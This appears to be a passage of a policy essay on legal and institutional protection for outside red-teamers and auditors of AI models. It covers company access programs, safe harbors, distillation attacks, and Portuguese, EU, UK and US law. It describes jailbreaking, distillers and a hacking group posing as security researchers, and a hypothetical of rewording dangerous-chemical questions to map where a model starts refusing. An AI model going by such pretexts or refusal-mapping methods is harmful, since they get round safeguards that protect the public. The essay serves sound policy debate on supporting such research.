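OpenAI also has a network of outside red-teamers. According to CyberScoop, the company selects members from applicants, commissions each project and decides whom to assign, and some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. The network can find flaws that OpenAI thought to look for, but because members don't choose the projects, it is a poor way to find flaws the company would rather not examine.

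Researcher access programs, through which academics apply for credits or deeper access, leave more of the choice to the researcher. The 2024 group complained that applicants without contacts at the company might never hear back, and it had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped. It drew these impressions from informal conversations and noted that some of the silence might just be a backlog.

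### Less restricted models for security work

In 2026 approved access grew fastest for people who use models to find flaws in other software. OpenAI started a program called Trusted Access for Cyber, and in April it offered verified users a model that refused fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the first places would go to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be picking winners and losers in cybersecurity. Vetting almost inevitably favors some applicants over others, but OpenAI said it would widen access over time.

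By August the program was part of a larger one called Daybreak, and OpenAI added GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders. Many of them had been facing high refusal rates at all the leading companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5 with stricter guardrails against misuse, according to Johnson's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026).

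These programs help penetration testers a great deal but do little for people who audit the models. When OpenAI introduced Trusted Access, it told members that they still had to follow its usage policies and terms of use. A member can ask for help attacking a client's server if the client consents, but membership alone doesn't permit them to jailbreak the model and publish the results.

Approved users may also have less freedom to publish. Anthropic gave about 50 major organizations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing and initially required them to keep their discoveries confidential. Critics objected that this would leave smaller organizations exposed to flaws the members already knew about, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. In May 2026, Anthropic began allowing members to share findings, tools and code with regulators, software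 maintainers or the public if they followed responsible disclosure practices (Quartz, 2026).

The new rules are much better, and Anthropic deserves some credit for changing them within about a month of launching the program. But the findings mostly concerned other companies' software. Anthropic might be slower to agree when an evaluator's findings are about Claude itself.

### Approved users who lost access in August

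On August 19, 2026, several people with Daybreak Blue, one of OpenAI's two tiers of cyber access, found that they had lost it. They discussed it in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Some had used the access for weeks and one for just one day. They said they had received no warning, and the verification page treated them as new applicants.

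Someone apparently on OpenAI's staff replied in the thread that "a technical issue" had affected a limited number of users. The person told those users to verify their identities again and promised help by email. Some who did so reported that their new applications failed even when the identity check succeeded, and that after three attempts they could no longer apply.

In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user reports that support staff confirmed a technical issue had removed the user's access and advised reapplying. When the new application failed, staff said they could not restore the old approval or change the new result, which they called definitive.

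These reports come from the customers themselves, and some of the people who failed the second check may have been ineligible for reasons they didn't mention. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was punishing anyone's research, but the episode still shows a gap in approved access. OpenAI had approved these people and admitted its error, but apparently gave its support staff no way to fix it. The 2024 proposal's promise to reinstate wrongly penalized accounts would have covered them only if a technical fault counts as a penalty. A better promise would cover any loss of access that the researcher didn't cause.

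### Distillers who pose as researchers

The main objection to safe harbors is that distillers would claim their protection. Something similar has already happened. Distillers set up fraudulent accounts through Anthropic's security research programs, and the hacking group APT31 told Gemini it was doing security research. If a provider promised never to suspend anyone who claimed to be a researcher, every competent distiller would claim to be one.

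Longpre's group answered that a safe harbor depends on conduct. Anyone found on review to have broken the rules would get no protection, so malicious users would be no better off than before. This answer is convincing for lawsuits. A distiller who claimed the legal safe harbor would have to explain what they did with the model's answers, and the provider could still sue if the explanation was inadequate.

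The answer is much weaker for accounts, because by the time anyone reviews the case, the copier already has the model's outputs, and a foreign laboratory using false names has little to fear from losing an appeal. A technical safe harbor therefore needs some check before or during the testing. The 2024 wording allows such a check because it calls for reasonable efforts, not immunity.

Query budgets are probably the least intrusive check. Suppose a provider let each approved project send 100,000 queries without interruption. The three laboratories that Anthropic accused in February 2026 sent more than 16 million, so they would have needed at least 160 approved projects to collect as many answers. Persuading universities to sponsor 160 fake studies would be much harder than opening thousands of fake accounts, which resellers can do.

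A budget that size would let an honest evaluator measure ten refusal rates near 50% to within one percentage point, but only two failure rates near 1% to within 0.1 points. Evaluators of rare failures would therefore need a way to ask for more. The budget would protect a provider against someone copying most of a model's abilities, which is what the companies say they fear. It would not stop narrow, small-scale imitation, since a few thousand answers were enough to improve Khilar's student model.

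Identity checks make it harder for someone trying to copy a model to pose as 160 applicants. OpenAI verifies Daybreak members' identities and has tightened its login requirements. According to SecurityBrief US, members who don't adopt stronger authentication lose access to the most advanced cyber models, and the requirement makes stolen credentials less useful to attackers. Neither measure shows what a verified person will do with the model's answers. A real graduate student could give them to a rival laboratory, though someone who has given a real name has more to lose.

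These checks burden some researchers more than others. A well-known Stanford professor loses a few minutes, but someone who works for another technology company, or who tests a model that their own government favors, may be unable to give their name. Critics also risk being rejected, because a provider that knows who is applying can turn down people who embarrassed it before and blame a shortage of places.

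Foreign researchers, such as those at a university in Toronto, can pass all of a provider's checks and still be refused access because of US government restrictions. Anthropic's bug bounty excludes residents of countries under US sanctions. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later that month, at the president's request, OpenAI limited its new Sol model to customers the Trump administration had approved, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

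Research keys might let a provider trace a tester's queries without requiring the tester's name. Anthropic's bounty program already has something similar. Testers must register their accounts with an email address from HackerOne and put their HackerOne username in every request, so Anthropic can separate their traffic from everyone else's. Longpre and colleagues still count this program among the three that accept anonymous reports.

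The provider can use an auditor's key to identify which queries are tests, so it could give them special treatment. An auditor could repeat some questions from an unmarked account and compare the answers, but that account would have no protection. A university could solve this by keeping a confidential list of its auditors' ordinary accounts. It would confirm that an account was on the list only when the provider was about to ban it.

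Under the 2024 proposal, though, the university would also be responsible for any misuse of its keys. If one student sold the model's answers to a distiller, the provider might cut off every laboratory on campus. A cautious administrator would probably approve fewer projects, and might first reject the studies most likely to annoy a company that also gives the university money or computing credits.

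Review after the fact is the least demanding option for anonymous, foreign and critical researchers, because they can start work without anybody's approval. Its drawback is delay. Anthropic received roughly 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026, and no reviewer with that workload can read a test plan. Researchers would need a separate queue with a deadline, and preferably a reviewer from outside the company. An anonymous researcher would also have to prove good faith without giving a name. They could, for example, write the test plan before starting and deposit it with a third party, who can later confirm that the queries followed it.

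## Laws that protect or authorize outside testing

A provider can withdraw its safe harbor at any time, and the safe harbor does not bind prosecutors. Legislators can give testers firmer protection by creating a defense against criminal charges, requiring companies to give researchers access, or permitting chosen bodies to run tests that would otherwise be crimes. Portugal, the European Union and the UK have each tried at least one of these approaches, but none of their laws clearly protects an ordinary customer who jailbreaks a chatbot for a safety study.

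### Portugal's defense for people who find flaws

In December 2025 Portugal amended its cybercrime law so that some security research is no longer a crime. The new Article 8.º-A covers acts that used to count as illegal access to a system or illegal interception of data, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research*. The decree that contains it took effect on April 3, 2026, according to the law firm ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). Unlike the US Justice Department's charging policy, the exemption is a law, so prosecutors cannot withdraw it.

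Portugal's exemption depends on how researchers behave, and they need no degree, employer or license. They may look only for flaws they did not create, and must disclose them to help improve security. They also may not seek economic advantage or violate personal data rules, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*. The decree requires them to report a flaw immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity center, and to do no more than is necessary to find it. It bans methods such as phishing and malware. Researchers must delete any data they obtain within ten days of the owner fixing the flaw.

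Portugal's legislators wrote the exemption with ordinary computer security in mind, so, like the Justice Department's policy, it covers some tests of AI models and not others. It covers tests for leaks of other customers' data and arguably jailbreaks, but almost certainly not studies of biased medical advice. Those studies probably don't need the exemption, though, because asking medical questions through a paid account is unlikely to be illegal access.

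The deletion rule also suits software flaws better than jailbreaks. A provider may never fully fix a jailbreak, so it is unclear when the ten days would start. If they did start, an evaluator might have to delete the model's replies, which other researchers need to check the result.

The Portuguese law imposes no obligations on the provider, which can still close the researcher's account or claim breach of contract, because the exemption covers only criminal liability. A researcher in Lisbon who tests an American company's model could also face a civil claim in the United States under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

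### The UK's unfinished reform

The UK's main hacking law, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime and has no defense for good-faith research. British courts have also read "unauthorized" more broadly than the US Supreme Court did in *Van Buren*. In 1999 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered the case of an American Express employee who could open any customer's account but had permission to open only those assigned to her. It held that her access to the others was unauthorized. A provider could argue by analogy that its customers have permission to ask ordinary questions but not to jailbreak the model. No court appears to have ruled on this argument, but British testers have more reason to worry about it than American ones.

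In December 2025 Security Minister Dan Jarvis said the government was looking at a defense for researchers who "spot and share vulnerabilities", Computer Weekly reported. In February 2026 the opposition's technology spokesman, Ben Spencer, proposed a clause that would have required the government to review within a year whether a defense was needed, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). In May the government announced that it would amend the 1990 Act through a National Security Bill. The defense does not appear to have become law.

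The government's plan may be much narrower than Jarvis's promise. People briefed on it told The Record that the defense would apply only to scanning internet-connected systems, and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). Researchers would also have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. Only about 300 people hold that accreditation, around 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 who work in the sector. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

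Such a defense would be nearly useless for auditing a model, even for those 300 people. Sending jailbreaks to a chatbot is not scanning. If a tester had to stop at the first bad reply, she would learn that the model can fail but have only a very rough idea of how often. She would also have to run the tests herself. The Record's sources objected that the plan does not address AI agents that test software on their own, and it might also be unclear whether she could use a script to send 9,600 questions and another model to grade the replies.

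Supporters of reform have concentrated on conventional security work too. In *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, the CyberUp Campaign asks for a legal defense that includes vulnerability research and threat intelligence (the study of attackers and their methods). One supporter quoted by Computer Weekly wanted legal certainty for defenders who use AI tools. Those defenders use AI to test other systems, so a law written for them could still leave out people who test the AI models themselves.

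### A right to data from large platforms

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organization, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. They must also publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, the company has to provide data relevant to "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to public health or elections.

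This arrangement has a big advantage over a company's own access program, because the company does not choose the researchers. The company has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, but the regulator decides.

A separate rule covers data that is already public on the platform. Nonprofits can use this rule without belonging to a research organization, though they must meet several of the same conditions. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. Few other regulators have punished a company for using its terms to keep researchers out.

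Article 40 is less useful for studying AI models. It covers a chatbot only if the chatbot is part of a designated service or the Commission designates it separately, and API access is not a platform or a search engine in the ordinary sense. The rule on public data is of little help with chatbots because their replies are usually visible only to the person who asked. The right to receive data also does not include permission to send jailbreaks.

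Where Article 40 does apply, however, researchers could use the company's records to find out how often the model fails real users. Outside probing cannot measure this, because an auditor who sends 10,000 invented prompts learns only how often the model fails on those prompts. Since the records contain personal data, a regulator would probably insist on strict safeguards or allow researchers to see only totals.

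### The EU code's promise not to retaliate

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI come closer to what red-teamers want. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code, published on July 10, 2025, as a voluntary tool to help providers comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may use other ways to show that they comply, and the Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026.

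The code's safety chapter covers models powerful enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. Its drafters discussed dropping the requirement for independent external evaluation but kept it in the final version, as Technology's Legal Edge reports in *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Appendix 3.5 lets a provider skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. The similarity exemption could apply widely, because a company that releases a new version every few months will often be able to argue that little has changed.

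The code's measure on post-market monitoring also requires access after a model's release. Unless the similarity exemption applies, providers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This would help an evaluator whose tests of Fable 5 mostly measured its classifiers, or one who needs the raw reasoning to check a published score. Providers may not train on the evaluators' prompts or the model's replies to them without permission.

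The same measure contains the undertaking not to retaliate. Providers promise to take no legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. "Technical" presumably includes closing an account, so the code combines the legal and technical safe harbors that Longpre's group proposed in 2024. In return, evaluators may not:

- deliberately disrupt the service
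- deliberately misuse confidential user data
- use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
- use their findings to threaten anyone

They also have to follow the provider's disclosure procedure. The provider can delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when the findings would materially increase the risk. That is a much firmer limit on delays than the nondisclosure agreements in some companies' jailbreak bounties set.

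Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI had signed the code by August 2025. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, signed only the safety chapter, which includes these promises. Meta refused to sign.

The promise seems to cover only evaluators the provider has given access under this measure. Providers have to publish their criteria for assessing applications, but they still choose whom to admit. OpenAI can therefore keep its promise to the evaluators it selects and still ban everyone else for "unsolicited safety testing". A small image company like Midjourney probably falls outside the chapter, so the code would not have protected Southen or Boucher.

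It is also unclear what evaluators could do if a provider broke its commitments under the code. The Commission supervises the code, and evaluators may not be able to enforce it in court. They could complain to the Commission's AI Office, which can ask the provider for information and, for breaches of the AI Act itself, seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model. A provider cannot refuse these experts, but they work for the regulator and choose their questions accordingly.

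### Permission to test for child abuse images

A provider's consent does not protect a tester when the test itself is a crime. Someone who gets an image model to produce a realistic sexual image of a child has probably committed the offense of making an indecent image under English law, even if he wanted to report the failure. Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they try to run such tests. As a result, they cannot find out when their safeguards fail or check that a fix works.

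Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on April 29, lets a minister make regulations that give authorized testers a defense when they investigate whether someone has made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or test whether it could be used that way. The government at first planned to cover only child abuse images. Hanson's amendments extended the power to extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and text such as advice on grooming children.

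The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* describes a system in which Parliament would have to approve the regulations, but ministers could then authorize individual testers without going back to it. Ministers could attach conditions to an authorization, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw it. They could also make breaking the conditions an offense punishable by a fine. The government wants to approve new testers quickly, which is sensible, but Parliament would not vote on who they are.

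The UK government said technology companies and child safety charities would be able to take part in the testing, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. It also planned to have a group of experts oversee the work. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) lists the group's tasks as protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks of illegal images and supporting researchers, who could find the work distressing.

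The power took effect on June 29, 2026, but the government does not appear to have made any regulations under it. Until it does, nobody can receive an authorization, and testers face the same risks as before.

The Act also creates an offense that could apply to testers, though it is not yet in force. It will be illegal to make, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says the target is offenders who optimize models to produce abuse images, not AI developers. But the definition covers any "thing" made or adapted to help create such images, including information in electronic form. A red-teamer's file of prompts that reliably defeats an image model's safeguards might fit that description. Trying to prevent crime is a defense, but the red-teamer would have to prove it after prosecutors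 had charged her.

Even an authorized charity would need the provider's cooperation. Section 111 protects testers from prosecution but does not oblige a company to give them an account, lift its ban on jailbreaks or fix what they find. It also does not require companies to test their own models.

The table compares the European and British measures.

| Measure | Who qualifies | What it allows | What the provider must do | What remains exposed |
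|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal's defense, in force | Anyone who meets the conditions | Finding and reporting security flaws | Nothing | Bans, contract claims, studies of bias |
| UK hacking law reform, planned | Reportedly about 300 accredited British nationals | Scanning until a flaw appears | Nothing | Jailbreaks and nearly all testers |
| Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, in force | Researchers approved by a regulator; nonprofits for public data | Studying a platform's data | Hand over the data | Jailbreaks, and models outside designated services |
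| EU code of practice, voluntary | Evaluators the provider selects | Testing a model and publishing the results | Give free access and not retaliate | Everyone the provider does not select |
| UK testing for abuse images, awaiting regulations | Testers a minister authorizes | Tests that would otherwise be crimes | Nothing | Unauthorized tests, bans |

### The same test in the United States

American testers face a similar problem. Federal law treats a computer-generated image as child pornography if it is practically indistinguishable from an image of a real child in a sexual act, and a separate statute covers obscene drawings and other images of children. Neither has an exception for safety testing. People who possess fewer than three child pornography images have a defense if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. But that defense doesn't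 cover producing the images, and a test large enough to measure a failure rate could easily generate more than two.

The US Constitution may protect some private possession of obscene AI-generated images. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed one charge against a man accused of using an AI model to make obscene images of children, because the Supreme Court has long protected the possession of obscene material at home. The judge let other charges continue, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal. The protection is of little use to a university or company laboratory because it applies to possession at home. Britain has no equivalent rule. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) compares the two countries' laws for forensic investigators.

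Testers can avoid the offense by checking separately whether a model produces sexual images of adults and whether it produces ordinary pictures of children. A model that does both may be able to combine them, so this result is a reasonable warning sign. But it does not show whether the model's safeguards would block the combined request, which is what the provider most needs to know.

Congress does not appear to have enacted a defense like the UK's. A related Senate bill from 2025, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would encourage developers to screen their training data for abuse images and give them limited protection from liability when they do. It covers images already in a dataset, not new ones that a tester might cause a model to produce. Many states have their own laws against AI-generated abuse images, so testers might still face state prosecution even with a federal exemption.

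### Official evaluators in American law

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws in their models. Stanford HAI concluded in 2025 that the companies had kept this promise unevenly, and urged policymakers to make a safe harbor for good-faith research a top priority. American lawmakers have since paid more attention to official evaluation.

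The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model and provide materials such as code and weights on request, so the official evaluators would see far more than outsiders can. The bill does not appear to protect anyone else who tests those models, and other frontier AI proposals before Congress in late 2026 also rely mainly on official evaluation. The safe harbors that critics want to add to H.R. 8283 would protect researchers from that bill's penalties but not from a provider's ban.

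State laws have a similar gap. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how far they involved outside evaluators. It protects certain employees who report dangers, and lets members of the public report serious safety incidents to the state. But it does not protect an outsider who reports an incident from having her account closed for the jailbreaks that revealed it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, puts duties on developers and creates a state office to oversee them. The act does not appear to include a safe harbor for independent testers.

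Official evaluation is still valuable because a government can demand access that no company would give a stranger, and it can act on what it finds. But officials have limited staff and tend to concentrate on catastrophic risks. For example, a film artist found that Midjourney reproduced frames from *Joker*, which a government laboratory testing for bioweapons would have had no reason to look for.

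### Testers without an institution

Any legal protection for good-faith research has to define who or what it protects, and legislators often use credentials because they are easy to check. Jen Ellis, who advises the British government on cybersecurity policy, told The Record that tying the planned defense to professional roles would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Others called the accreditation rule "pay to play" and warned that it could exclude academics, hobbyists and people who work for small companies.

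The government is cautious because a broad defense might help criminals in court. British industry replies that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive laws, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting criminals as a result. Industry is not neutral, since it wants the reform, but its reply is persuasive. A thief who steals data and demands money would fail Portugal's conditions whatever his qualifications. Accreditation shows that someone is competent and lets a professional body discipline them, but it is little evidence of what they did with a particular flaw.

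The argument for requiring testers to have credentials is much stronger when tests could produce child abuse images. A person who wants the images could pose as a tester, and the images are harmful even if nobody publishes them. Limiting this testing to a short list of supervised bodies seems right. Extending that limit to all AI testing would be a mistake, because most tests produce only text, most of it harmless.

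Defining good faith by conduct still puts researchers without legal advice at a disadvantage. Researchers may find out whether they met the conditions only after an investigation has begun. A university has lawyers who can advise its researchers beforehand, but someone working alone may give up. The Record describes a researcher who had entered a criminal's network and raised his concerns with a senior police officer. The officer told him not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups objected that nobody can build a business or buy insurance on the basis of such an assurance.

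BILETA (2026), an association of academics who study law and technology, asked the British government to include safe harbors for red-teaming high-risk models in its planned AI Growth Lab, a program for trying out new technology under relaxed rules. That could assure testers of legal protection before they start, but if protection depended on joining the program, it would probably suit organizations better than individuals.

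A law based on conduct, like Portugal's, could have given Boucher some help with Midjourney even though he had no institution behind him. It would have let him report the flaw privately to a national center, though he would still have had to argue that unwanted nudity was a security flaw. It might also have made him less afraid to open a second account to check whether Midjourney had fixed the problem, but it would not have required Midjourney to restore his first account.

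## Rules for telling an audit from an attack

Johnson reported in October that NIST will have to define "distillation attack" if Congress passes the AI Cyber Defense Act. When judges, lawmakers and providers decide whether to punish someone for probing a model, they have to tell any kind of attack, not just distillation, from an audit. They could use any of five rules.

| Rule | Test | Evidence needed |
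|---|---|---|
| Permission | Did the provider allow this probing before it began? | Terms of service, written exceptions |
| Purpose | Did the tester mainly want to establish and report how the model behaves? | Test plan, private messages, funding, earlier publications |
| Conduct | Did the tester commit fraud, evade a block or disrupt the service? | Registration and payment records, network logs, warnings sent to the tester |
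| Use | Did anyone train a competing model on the answers? | Training data and code, the suspected copy |
| Harm | Did the probing cause or risk damage out of proportion to its value? | Outages, losses, what abusers learned and could already get elsewhere |

The provider has most of the evidence about whether the tester had permission and how they behaved, while the tester has most of the evidence about why they probed the model and how the results will be used. Nobody has much evidence about harm while the queries are still arriving.

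### Six cases

Suppose nobody has asked a provider for special approval, and it discovers the following:

- Benchmark run: a university sends 100,000 test questions from one account in its own name and publishes the scores.
- Bias audit: researchers open 20 accounts under invented names, some male and some female, to see whether a chatbot gives men and women different salary advice.
- Safeguard map: a researcher using her own name rewords questions about dangerous chemicals, step by step, to find where the model begins to refuse. She publishes the map.
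- Research model: a university trains a small model on 10,000 of the closed model's answers, to study how habits pass between models.
- Rival's evaluation: a competing company buys access openly, tests the model and publishes an unfavorable report.
- Concealed campaign: a company uses thousands of fake accounts to collect answers and trains a commercial rival on them.

In the table, "pass" means that the probing is acceptable under the rule, and "fail" means that it counts as an attack.

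| Case | Permission | Purpose | Conduct | Use | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Bias audit | Fail: false registration details | Pass | Fail: false names | Pass | Pass |
| Safeguard map | Unclear: OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" | Pass | Unclear: rewording might count as evasion | Pass | Unclear: depends on what she publishes |
| Research model | Fail at Anthropic, probably pass at OpenAI | Pass | Pass | Pass: it doesn't compete | Pass |
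| Rival's evaluation | Pass, until the provider withdraws permission | Unclear: mixed motives | Pass | Pass | Pass, if the report is accurate |
| Concealed campaign | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Probably fail, but the damage is hard to measure |

Hardly anyone would object to the results for the benchmark run or the concealed campaign. The results for the other four cases depend on which rule one picks.

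### Letting the audited company choose

A rule based on permission is the easiest to apply, because testers can read the company's terms before they start. But it has a serious flaw, because it lets the company being audited choose its auditor and withdraw permission after a bad report.

A television investigation from the 1990s shows what permitted access can miss. In *Desnick v. American Broadcasting Companies*, Chief Judge Posner (1995) describes how the owner of a chain of eye clinics let an ABC crew film a cataract operation and interview staff in Chicago. ABC also sent seven people with hidden cameras to the chain's other offices, posing as patients. Two were under 65, so Medicare would not have paid for their surgery, and the clinics told them they didn't need any. The clinics told four of the other five that they did. A professor hired by ABC examined those four and concluded that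 they didn't need surgery.

The clinics would never have agreed to the hidden visits. Seven visits is a small sample. If the clinics had made their four recommendations at random, neither younger tester would have received one about one time in seven. A bias auditor who wants firmer evidence needs more testers, and online that usually means inventing more accounts.

Permission is also a poor basis for public penalties. Sokhansanj (2026) objects in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that if every breach of a provider's terms counts as theft, "the concept has no limiting principle." Requiring permission makes more sense for special access. Nobody has a natural right to a version of a model with its safeguards lowered, and the provider can reasonably decide who gets one.

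### Motives are hard to prove

In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford contrasts distillation attacks with the official distillation services some providers sell, and writes that "the difference is intent." This rule fits most people's intuition about the concealed campaign, but a provider sees only prompts, and honest testers can send the same prompts as attackers.

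Claiming a good purpose is easy, and distillers have posed as researchers before. A court can check someone's purpose better than a provider can, because it can order them to hand over messages and training code, but that takes months.

Purpose can also be mixed. The rival in the fifth case may want both to warn the public and to take the other company's customers, and its employees may disagree about which matters more. That probably shouldn't matter if the report is accurate. Reid Southen was gathering evidence against Midjourney, but that didn't make his film stills any less real. Purpose seems more useful for deciding how severely to treat wrongdoing than for deciding whether any occurred.

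### Auditors who hide their names

Many writers on distillation, including Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, arrive at some version of the conduct rule. The NSA, FBI and CISA take a similar view. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the abuse alleged in their September advisory consisted of coordinated extraction, misuse of accounts, proxy networks and attempts to bypass controls. The rule is also practical because the provider's own records contain most of the evidence.

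A rule that treats hiding the auditor's identity as a sign of attack would misclassify bias audits that depend on it. A provider that recognizes an auditor can behave better for the auditor than for everyone else. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) models this problem mathematically, with a company that follows the auditor's running estimate of bias and falsifies answers to lower it. The paper's method can still recover a good estimate, though it needs more queries, if each comparison the auditor requests has less than a 50% chance of being falsified. A company that knows exactly which questions come from the auditor could exceed that limit. Hiding the auditor's identity is one way to keep the company from knowing.

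American courts have dealt with useful deception before. The judge in *Sandvig* declined to treat fake profiles on hiring sites as a crime, and *Desnick* explains more fully why some lies matter less than others. Posner wrote that a restaurant critic who hides her identity does not trespass, while a competitor who poses as a customer to steal trade secrets does. All his examples involved fraud, so he reasoned that "the answer can have nothing to do with fraud" and looked to the interest that trespass law protects. In *Desnick*, ABC's testers had entered offices open to anyone who wanted an eye examination, filmed only professional conversations with themselves, and disrupted nothing. The court compared them to people who test for housing discrimination, according to LexPlug's *Desnick v. American Broadcasting Co*.

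Trespass in a building is only an analogy for sending queries to a server, and Posner admitted that even his own lines were "not bright". Still, his reasoning suggests a better conduct rule, which is to judge a lie by what it achieved. Providers restrict their services by country, professional license and past behavior. Someone who lies to get around one of those restrictions gets a service the provider would not have sold them. An American auditor who registers as "Maria Lopez" gets the same chatbot she could have had under her own name. The provider might have turned her away if it had known about the audit, but its objection would have been to the audit rather than to her as a customer.

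Under this narrower rule, the bias audit passes and the concealed campaign still fails. Borrowing a real person's login would also fail. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld hacking convictions against people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website. The rule is still harsh on a researcher who returns after a mistaken ban, because she too has evaded a restriction, but a working appeals process would help her more than a better definition.

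### What happens to the answers

The use rule directly addresses what providers say they fear. It also matches the norm Toner described for academic distillation, so the research model satisfies it.

The rule would condemn a good part of the industry, though, if it were applied strictly. Sokhansanj recounts that Elon Musk, asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, replied that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies." Pressed for a yes, he said "Partly," according to Interconnects. Lambert writes there that Ai2's own Olmo models draw on a mix of open and closed models. He adds that providers have mostly not enforced their bans on competing models, and that he knows of only one prominent case before the recent Chinese ones in which a company lost access. With so many companies breaking the rule, a provider could ignore its friends and act against a rival that had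 just published an unfavorable evaluation.

The use rule also does not cover harmful disclosure. The researcher who maps a safeguard has not trained a model, so her work counts as an audit even if she publishes prompts that get the model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The same test also counts as an audit when a criminal runs it and keeps the results to himself.

Some auditors can reduce suspicion by collecting answers that would make poor training data. Ajarra and Basu study models that make decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and measure unfairness as the largest gap between any two groups' average outcomes. If a lender approves 70% of one group, 60% of another and 45% of a third, the gap is 25 percentage points. An auditor could rebuild the whole model from its answers and measure the copy, but that is extraction. In their alternative, the auditor compares members of different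 groups and learns only enough to estimate the gap and see where it is widest.

In their experiments, the estimates were accurate while several models still fitted all the answers. They also proved that choosing a limited set of comparisons that would identify the model is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it in general.

This is a useful standard for auditors, because it shows that they took no more than they needed. It works poorly for chatbots, because their replies are text that can be used as training data. Limiting what auditors can see also makes it easier for a dishonest company to mislead them, and Ajarra and Basu find a trade-off between keeping a model confidential and auditing it reliably.

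### Damage that nobody can see yet

All of these rules exist because of harm, but harm is the hardest criterion to apply. Even with years of data, it may be unclear how much damage a campaign did. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax did, yet it makes some of China's strongest models. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of what the copier gained. He wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, and whether open models already offer the same help.

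A harm rule also has to exclude some real losses. An accurate report of a serious flaw may cost a provider millions in sales, but that can't make the report an attack. The law already provides a remedy for inaccurate reports. In *Desnick*, the court rejected the trespass claim over the hidden cameras but let the clinic pursue a defamation claim over the broadcast's accusation that staff had rigged a machine. The rival's evaluation could be treated the same way, with the provider free to dispute the findings but not the legitimacy of the testing.

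Researchers can't know beforehand how much harm their work will do, but they can estimate it. The Menlo Report, the US Department of Homeland Security's 2012 ethical guidance for computer research, calls on researchers to assess risks and benefits systematically and to minimize harm. For the safeguard map, that might mean stopping early and withholding the prompts. An ethics board can check such a plan in advance, but the plan is much weaker evidence for a provider that has never seen it and is watching someone ask about nerve agents.

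### Fraud plus training

Combining two rules can remove the worst mistakes of each. For federal sanctions, the best combination is fraud plus training. The government would have to show both that someone lied to get around an access restriction and that they either used the answers to train a commercial rival or knowingly supplied them for that purpose.

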